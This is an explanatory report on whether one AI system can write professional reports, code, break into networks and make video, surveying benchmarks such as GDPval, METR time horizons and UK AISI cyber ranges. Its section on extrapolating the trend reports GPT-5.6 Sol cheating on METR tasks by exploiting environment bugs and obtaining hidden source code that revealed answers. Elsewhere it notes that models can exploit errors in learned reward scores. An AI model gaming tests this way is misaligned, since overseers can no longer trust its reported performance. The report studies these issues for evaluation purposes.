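# Could one AI system write reports, write code, break into networks and make video? The evidence and the signs of progress

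## What counts as one system and what counts as broad capability

By late 2026, general-purpose language models can write professional reports, write software and break into computer networks, though unevenly. Realistic video mostly comes from other models. A language model can call a video model, and one application can offer both, so whether one system can do all four depends on what counts as one system.

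A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, then train further to follow instructions and finish tasks. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the network's outputs. The weights stay fixed after training, and anyone with a copy of them and the code to run them has the model. Text, images, audio and video are modalities, meaning kinds of input or output. Many models accept more modalities than they produce, so a model may be able to describe a photograph but not produce one.

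On its own, a model only turns an input into an output. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools, which might include a terminal, a browser or another model. The model outputs a command, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new input. The loop repeats until the task ends or the budget runs out. A product, such as a chat application, is what a customer uses, and it may send different requests to different models without the customer noticing.

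Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. When the best models all score close to the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and no longer separates them, even if they still differ a good deal in skill. Scores also depend on the harness, the software around the model in a test, which sets its tools, memory and budget. The same weights may fail a long coding task in a harness that stops after ten minutes and pass it in one that allows a day.

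### Three readings of "one system"

Suppose someone asks for a four-page report on why a city's water bills have risen and a one-minute video that explains the findings to residents.

On the strictest reading, one system is one set of weights, so the network that writes the report must also generate the frames of the video. A language model that outputs only text can't generate frames, but it can write a program that draws moving charts and captions, and running that program produces a good explanatory video. This works for diagrams but not for lifelike footage of a burst water main, which is impractical to write out as drawing commands.

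A looser reading counts one agent as one system. The language model writes the report, drafts a script, sends it to a separate video model, checks the clip, requests another if something is wrong, and combines the results. Engineers call this a pipeline. The user gets everything they asked for. The main weakness is that the video may show figures that appear nowhere in the report, because the video model received only a paragraph of instructions and not the billing data that the language model processed.

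On the loosest reading, a product counts as one system if a user can type a request into one box and get back a report and a video, however it produces them. A company can meet this standard by buying access to another company's video model. Such a product may be very useful to customers, but it is weak evidence about what any AI model has learned.

The best definition of "one system" depends on the purpose. A researcher studying whether learning one skill helps a neural network with another has to look at the weights. For misuse, the agent is the more sensible unit, because a break-in does the same harm whether the agent runs on one model or two. Forecasters also have to choose a definition, and the forecasting platform Metaculus includes a "unified system" condition in its question about general AI.

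### The four skills

The skills differ in what the system receives, what it produces and how anyone can tell whether it succeeded.

| Skill | What goes in | What comes out | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | A brief, source documents, often data | A document, slide deck or spreadsheet | Experts grade the work or compare it with a professional's |
| Code | A description of a fault or a wanted feature, plus the existing files | New or changed files | A computer runs tests on the result |
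| Intrusion | An objective and a starting point in a simulated network | A series of actions inside that network | The agent reaches the objective, or a defined stage on the way |
| Video | A text description, sometimes with an image | Moving pictures, often with sound | People watch competing clips and choose the one they prefer |

Video is the only one of the four skills whose output isn't text. Reports and code are text, and so are the commands an agent issues to move through a network. So one neural network that outputs only text can in principle acquire the other three skills. The last column of the table instead divides the skills by how their results can be checked. A machine can check the outcomes of code and intrusion, while reports and video need human judgement.

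Checkable outcomes make reinforcement learning easier. In this method, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and the training program adjusts the weights to favour what the model did in the high-scoring attempts. If software tests do the scoring, an attempt may take seconds of computer time, and developers can run enormous numbers of them without human involvement. Reports are harder to score because an expert may need an hour to read one, and a second expert may disagree with the first. Developers therefore train another model to predict human ratings and use its predictions as the score. But the predictions contain errors that the model being trained can learn to exploit, for instance by producing text that is longer or more confident but no better.

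Software tests also make progress easier to measure. Anyone can rerun the same tests on a new model next year and compare the results directly, whereas a panel of judges changes its membership and its expectations. A video clip that impressed viewers two years ago may now look poor beside its rivals. But tests catch only what their writer thought of, so code can pass them and still be badly built, and a model may find a way to pass without doing the work. A simulated network may also lack the human defenders that a real one has. Parts of a report can also be checked, such as whether the totals add up and the cited documents exist.

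### Definitions of breadth

There is no agreed measure of how broad an AI system is. None of the three definitions compared here names all four skills. Two concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means an AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The third helps determine which companies must comply with a European law.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems on two scales, performance (depth) and generality (breadth). Performance is measured against people who have the relevant skill, which for English writing means adults who are literate and fluent in English. An "Emerging" system equals or somewhat exceeds an unskilled person. "Competent" starts at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th and "Exceptional" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms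 everyone. Generality is either narrow or general. A general system gets the level it reaches on most tasks, so it can be much better than its rating at some of them. The paper rates the chatbots of September 2023 as Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging overall.

Morris and colleagues placed the image generator DALL-E 2 in the narrow column, at Expert level, because its pictures were better than most people can draw. They don't discuss video generators, which would presumably have gone in the same column. They don't name network intrusion either, although they lean towards testing dangerous capabilities because most of these also have legitimate uses. The bigger gap is that they don't list the tasks that make up generality or specify what share of them a system must master, though they expect the share to be very high. A model that writes, codes and breaks into networks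 but makes no video might therefore be general or not, depending on which tasks others put on the list. They do say the list should consist of realistic work that people value, even where a traditional automatic metric would be easier to use. That favours including reports and video, the two skills that are awkward to score.

A scale with only two grades of breadth is also rather coarse. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made this objection in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality for agents, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are. Adding video to a system that already writes and codes could count as progress on a scale like that, but it may not change the system's grade on the two-grade scale.

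*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. The list has ten domains, each worth 10% of a total score: literacy, mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, vision, hearing, speed, working memory, long-term memory storage and long-term memory retrieval. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

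The list includes writing up to essay length. A model earns all three points for writing if it scores 4 out of 6 on the writing prompts of the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, and GPT-4 already earned all three. This standard is far below that of a professional report with sources and data. The list also includes video, but only short, simple clips, such as a grizzly bear catching a fish, which are worth one point. GPT-5 got two of the three points for generating images and video combined. Essays and video together account for four of the 100 points.

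Hendrycks and colleagues leave coding and intrusion out of their AGI score. They set out to measure basic cognitive abilities, not "specialized economically valuable know-how", and they treat hacking under a separate heading, "Cyberwarfare AI", meaning an AI that can design and carry out sophisticated, multi-stage campaigns against critical infrastructure. They note that such an AI could arrive before or after AGI. A model could therefore become far better at software and intrusion without scoring higher, unless the improvement also showed up in an ability the score measures, such as reasoning or memory.

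*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out another defect in the total. Because the total is a plain average, great strength in one domain can hide the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They give the example of a system that scores 90% but has no long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, identifies a further ambiguity in the definition, which leaves out autonomous agency and doesn't settle whether good answers to prompts are enough. This hardly matters for an essay, but an intrusion requires an agent to pursue an objective through many steps without being prompted for each one.

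The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" (quoted in Open Future, 2025). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) interpret this definition. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. The threshold is roughly the amount of computation used to train a model with a billion weights, small by current standards, on a large dataset.

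One kind of output is enough to meet that test, so the European Commission would normally count a large model that only makes video as general-purpose, while Morris and colleagues would most likely call it narrow. The Commission reasons that language, images and video are each flexible enough to serve many distinct tasks. It allows exceptions, so a smaller model may qualify if it is general enough, and a larger one may fall outside the category. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists transcription, image upscaling, weather forecasting and gaming as specialisms that can take a model out of the category. Reports and code both count as text, so the test doesn't distinguish between them.

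The European rules treat intrusion as a danger rather than a sign of broad capability. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models must address the risk of "cyber offence". The Act presumes that a model is in this group once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower threshold. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they set out how the Commission reads the Act. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

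The definitions also differ on what counts as one system, though only implicitly. Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do, not by the process behind it. They do this mainly to avoid requiring human-like thought or consciousness, but the same principle would let a pipeline of several models count as one system. Their table is even broader, and includes Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, as its example of a general system without AI. Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter. They switch off external tools in their tests of common sense and long-term memory, and they call heavy reliance on search a "capability contortion" that hides a weakness. They set no such rule for images and video, so it's unclear whether a language model that called a separate video model would get credit.

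The AI Act regulates the model separately from the systems that companies build on it, which is close to the strict reading. That reading is hard to apply because developers keep changing weights. If a company trains a general model further on code, the weights change, so the strict reading counts the result as a second system. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies an existing model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most specialised variants use far less than that.

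## Tests of written reports

Many tests of report writing use another AI model as the judge because expert graders are slow. OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, instead used professionals as judges.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, software developers and audio technicians. They come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). In each sector, the researchers chose the occupations that consist mostly of computer work and whose workers earn the most in total.

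People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the work a professional produced in response. In one, the technician for a touring band must draw a one-page stage plan as a PDF, with icons for every amplifier and microphone and numbered lists of inputs and outputs. At least three reviewers checked each task. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

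For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the human deliverable with a model's. They saw the request, the files and the unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained their choice. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally gave its own name.

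The main figure is the "win or tie" rate, the share of comparisons in which the grader judged the model's work to be as good as the professional's or better. A tie counts the same as a win, so a model that tied every comparison would score 100%.

When GDPval launched, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports much higher figures: 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI owns the benchmark and sells two of these four models, so independent results would be useful. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 flagship, doesn't include GDPval in its results tables.

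Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, still uses the 220 tasks, but it compares models with each other and uses models as judges. It reports Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. On its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* leaderboard in late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856). The margins of error were about 25 points, so these three were effectively level. No professional takes part in the comparisons, so the ratings can be used to tell whether models are improving but not how close they are to a professional.

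### Research reports and their citations

GDPval mostly supplies the documents a task needs, whereas research agents have to search the web for their own and write a long report with links to the sources they used. DeepResearch Bench, which Du and colleagues published in 2025, sets 100 doctoral-level research tasks in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. It scores the quality of the report and its citations separately.

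To grade quality, a judge model first weights comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability according to the task. It then scores the new report and a reference report against detailed criteria. The final score is the new report's total divided by the sum of both totals, multiplied by 100, so 50 means the two reports scored equally. In a worked example from *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a study of such graders, two reports on investment by rich governments scored 53.56 and 45.23 for comprehensiveness, and 58.24 and 51.12 for insight.

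To check citations, a judge model picks out each statement that has a link, fetches the linked page and decides whether the page supports the statement (*FS-Researcher*, 2026). The two resulting scores are the percentage of citations that are supported and the average number of supported citations per report.

The quality scores from 2026 are less impressive than GDPval's. *Don't Stop Early* (2026) reports a score of 52.44 for Tavily Research, a commercial research agent. The agent scored highest for insight and lowest for readability. In the benchmark's recommended set-up, the reference reports come from Gemini 2.5 Pro's research tool, and that model dates from 2025. On that basis, Tavily's agent was only slightly better than a year-old competitor, and the score doesn't measure how either compares with a human researcher.

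Citation results are harder to compare. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) uses DeepResearch Bench but omits the citation scores, noting that the number of supported citations depends on a report's length. It also uses ResearchRubrics, a 2025 benchmark with 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria covering both content and citation quality. Experts wrote the criteria, but a model grades the reports against them.

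### Persuasion

Another way to test writing is to measure its effect on readers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The researchers, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, registered their plans in advance.

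In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic. Conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. The human persuaders had cash incentives, and all except the random online workers could win a top prize of £1,000. The debaters chose the proposals and were paid to research them.

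| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement, against control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with the AI models in the same experiment, while the other rows use an average across experiments. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

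In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and the team detected no effect on a new donation decision.

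The AI models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier experiments that support this, in which including more facts mattered more than tailoring the message to the reader.

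Accuracy mattered much less. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false. This is a problem for judging reports by asking readers their opinion.

### What graders reward

GDPval's graders are harder to fool than paid survey participants because they know the field and have the source files, but presentation still affects their choices. When Patwardhan and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to check its work, inspect its pages as images and avoid excess verbosity, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Without these instructions, more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the original comparison and did especially well on layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy.

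The best reply is that presentation is part of the job. A client can't use a slide with text running off the edge, and a professional would be marked down for it too. The instruction to GPT-5 also discouraged padding, so the gain can't have come from length. I would still want separate scores for analysis and presentation, which Artificial Analysis provides in AA-Briefcase, a test built on business projects that span several simulated weeks.

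On that test, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra about 90 Elo points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's analysis was better than Sol's, but its presentation was worse, a difference that a single overall grade would not have shown.

Models used as judges may also be unreliable or biased. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The strongest argument for automated grading is that a second expert would do only slightly better. But 71% is modest, because two graders who tossed coins would agree half the time. The automated grader, which runs on GPT-5, also agreed less with the experts about strong OpenAI models, and other research has found that models favour their own output. DeepResearch Bench has a similar weakness because it recommends a Gemini model as the judge and uses reference reports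 that also came from a Gemini model.

Using different AI models as judges limits the influence of any one model's biases. An early version of GDPval-AA used Gemini 3 Pro as its only judge, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis now uses panels of three models from different companies. In AA-Briefcase, however, only one panel member decides each verdict, so the others can't correct its mistakes. The panel also wouldn't remove a bias that all three judges shared, such as a preference for confident prose.

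### Invented and misattributed sources

DeepResearch Bench can detect dead links and linked pages that don't support the claim. A false claim passes if the linked page also makes it, and the benchmark doesn't check statements without a link. *O-Researcher* (2026) calls this part of the benchmark "Factual Correctness", which overstates what it measures. *DREAM* (2026) and *CompareDR* (2026) both distinguish whether a source supports a claim from whether the claim is true.

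AA-Briefcase is weaker at checking citations. Its rubric graders never receive the files that a report cites and are instructed to check only that citations are present, specific and well-formed, so an invented reference in the right format could pass.

A stricter test is Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey. Judges compare each deliverable with the source documents, and a material invention reduces the score to zero even if the work meets every other criterion. Models are also improving. On a test of factual recall, Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share where it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. A rate of 51% is still high for a system that writes reports people may not check.

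### From one good document to dependable work

An average can also hide rare but serious failures. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of the GPT-5 deliverables that had been judged worse than a professional's. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of ratings the expert preferred the model's version. But about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Roughly 3% of all ratings were "catastrophic", a category for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

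Someone therefore has to check the work, which uses up much of the time saved. GPT-5 finished a task about 90 times faster than a professional, but reviewing the result took 109 minutes on average, and the professional had to redo the task if the result wasn't good enough. Including the time for review and rework, the estimated speed-up was 1.12 times. At a success rate of 85%, the same calculation gives about 2.3 times, with most of the remaining time spent on review.

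GDP.pdf tests reasoning over long professional documents, with about 13 criteria per task. GPT-6 Astra met all of them on 31% of attempts. A model could get that score by meeting each criterion about 91% of the time, if its errors were independent. Whether 31% is a poor result depends on whether the reader can accept one mistake.

Most of these tasks are also tidier than real work. GPT-5 did worse when GDPval cut its prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. At later stages of a project, AA-Briefcase gives models standard versions of the earlier work, so their early mistakes can't carry over. This makes scores comparable, because every model faces the same task. Longer tests include Agents' Last Exam, which OpenAI describes as a test of long professional workflows across 55 fields, and the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on whole freelance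 projects. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam.

### Evidence of breadth

GDPval is good evidence of breadth within office work, because the same model attempts tasks from all 44 occupations. At launch, the best models came close to parity in government and retail, but every model did poorly in some other sectors. Win rates also fell as tasks got longer.

The models that write these reports also take the coding tests, so developers evidently don't need a separate model for each. But progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the other. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra scored 62 on its index of coding agents, seven points above GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored about 45 Elo points below Sol on GDPval-AA. Astra took 24 steps per GDPval task, against 45 for Sol, so its lower score may reflect less work on each document. One pair of models isn't enough to show whether writing and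 coding scores generally rise together.

A single model name on a leaderboard can cover more than one set of weights. OpenAI notes that the GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary ChatGPT conversations differs slightly from the version it tested. The leading Claude entries on GDPval-AA carry the label "Default Fallback". A fallback is a second model that takes over when the first one refuses. For example, when OpenAI tested Claude Fable 5.1 on health questions, Claude Opus 5 answered the ones that Fable's provider blocked. If a second model contributes to a score, the score measures the two models together.

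## Tests of coding and of network intrusion

A computer can score tests of both coding and network intrusion, so researchers can set hundreds of tasks, some of which would take a professional days, and repeat them on each new model. They can also give both kinds of test to the same model, so if one system is gaining separate skills, the evidence should be clearest in these results.

### METR's time horizon

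METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, rates models by the length of the tasks they can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. This is how long people typically take to finish tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR begins by paying skilled people to do the tasks and timing them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the people have an average of about five years' relevant experience. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. METR uses estimates for some tasks because it has no reliable timings for them.

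The model then attempts each task six times (earlier rounds used about eight attempts, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*), and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight hours to sixteen. The curve can take this form:

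p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. For an 80% chance of success, (t/h)^b must equal one quarter. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours and a b of 1 therefore has an 80% horizon of one hour. If b is 0.5, the 80% horizon is only 15 minutes. So a model with a long 50% horizon may still be unreliable on much shorter tasks.

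The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though people often misread it as the time the agent can work on its own. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. An agent with a two-hour horizon can also succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

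### Extrapolating the trend

In the original paper, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. If the horizon is H today and keeps doubling every d months, it will be H × 2^(m/d) after m months. A three-hour horizon would therefore reach 24 hours after a year if it doubled every four months, but only 9.8 hours if it doubled every seven.

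*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast that went wrong within weeks. The median forecast was a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, up from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

That jump may be partly noise. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and the low end is about where Opus 4.5 already was (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

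The noise comes from a shortage of hard tasks. To locate the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because when METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it had measured them for only five of the 31 long tasks.

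Cheating makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or breaks the task's rules to get a better score. In one case, Sol obtained hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon is either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats such attempts, and METR doesn't consider either figure reliable.

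The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, but the ratio between any two models stays the same, and so does the doubling time. The reanalysis couldn't rule out one bias that would affect the trend. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are.

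METR has since added much longer tasks, in an update published in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update also includes open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Their judgement has evidently not reached the same standard as their coding.

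### Coding benchmarks and everyday coding

SWE-bench Verified, released in 2024, became the standard coding test. It consists of 500 real reports of faults or missing features from 12 Python projects. The model receives the project's files and the report, and has to produce a change that passes the tests. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) lists several weaknesses. One project, the web framework Django, supplies 46% of the tasks. The benchmark does nothing about contamination, the possibility that a model saw the answers in training. Developers also rarely publish margins of error with their scores.

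OpenAI abandoned the benchmark in February 2026, after an audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The audit also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A higher score could therefore reflect memorized answers as easily as better programming. SWE-bench Pro, a 2025 alternative, is also much less trusted now. It sets the same kind of task, so even a trustworthy score would be weak evidence of skill at other coding work, such as designing a program from scratch.

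Newer tests leave more room for improvement. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) combines software engineering and cybersecurity with nine other fields, including chip design, finance and law, and the best model scored 12% overall. Models therefore still fail most of the work in at least some of these fields, though the overall score doesn't show how well the best model codes. Artificial Analysis' coding index also gives different scores to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

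Benchmarks are tidier than everyday work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are contrived and that the people it timed are a small, biased sample. METR accepts part of this criticism. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and people attempt them without the background knowledge an employee would have. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole piece of work instead of running tests on it.

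OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time when writing the software that runs finished models.

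In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. At an 80% success rate, the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied.

OpenAI's figures show more progress at a lower success rate. Agents were more likely to finish a four-to-eight-hour task in October than a two-to-four-hour task in March. At that level of reliability, the length of task they could finish more than doubled in seven months. Both findings can be true if agents now complete some much longer tasks but still make avoidable mistakes on short ones. The mistakes on short tasks may matter more to an employer who has to check every result.

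### The length of intrusion tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) applied the time-horizon method to intrusion in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, using self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the others. It focuses on the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

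In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. AISI also estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software data, over roughly the same period and at the same 80% success rate.

| Measurement | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
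|---|---|---|
| AISI's intrusion tasks, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI's intrusion tasks, estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's software tasks, as AISI reads them | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The difference between the last two rows is too small to mean much. Leaving out any single model gives an AISI cyber estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's cyber trends predicted, and AISI didn't know whether they marked a faster trend or a one-off jump.

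Similar rates of growth don't mean similar levels of skill. A model could have a horizon of ten hours in software and one hour in intrusion, with both doubling every four months. The two datasets also overlap, because METR's suite contains cybersecurity tasks. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, at different absolute levels, so the match between coding and intrusion could simply reflect models getting better at most things.

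AISI's tasks are also becoming too easy. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, because without the limit models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable over time, but the published horizons therefore understate what an attacker using more tokens could get from the same model.

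### Simulated networks

A real intrusion usually takes many connected steps, and a weakness is useful only if it helps the attacker take a further step. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI began with "capture the flag" challenges, which are security puzzles from public competitions, but found them too simple and unrealistic. The challenges also did little to represent defenders watching the network. AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several machines.

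| Range | Set-up | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32 steps, small network, no active defence | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Same | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Same | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Small network, no active defence | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Stronger controls, no planted route | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
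| Zero Energy | Same | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | Same | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In April 2026, Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones from start to finish. In the first two ranges, the model starts with access to the network, so neither tests whether it could get in from outside. Each version had only ten runs, so the improvement from three successes to six could easily be chance. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version was stronger.

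All-or-nothing scores can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose an attack needs 32 independent steps and allows no retries. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete the attack in about 3% of runs. Raising that rate to 99% would raise completion to about 72%. Real agents can retry a failed step, so the effect is probably smaller for them. AISI also records how many steps each model completes, which shows progress that the number of completed attacks misses.

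Zero Energy, whose results AISI published in December 2026, is much harder. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike in the earlier ranges, AISI planted no route for the models to find and gave them only an objective.

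GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. Twelve successes in twelve runs make a true success rate below about 78% unlikely under the same conditions, though they don't prove that a model never fails.

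Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solve for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These are the hours the agent spent working, so they aren't comparable with METR's horizons, which measure how long tasks take humans. The high success rate helps keep the cost per solve low, because a model that succeeded in three runs out of ten would need more than three runs, on average, for each success.

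### What the Zero Energy result leaves open

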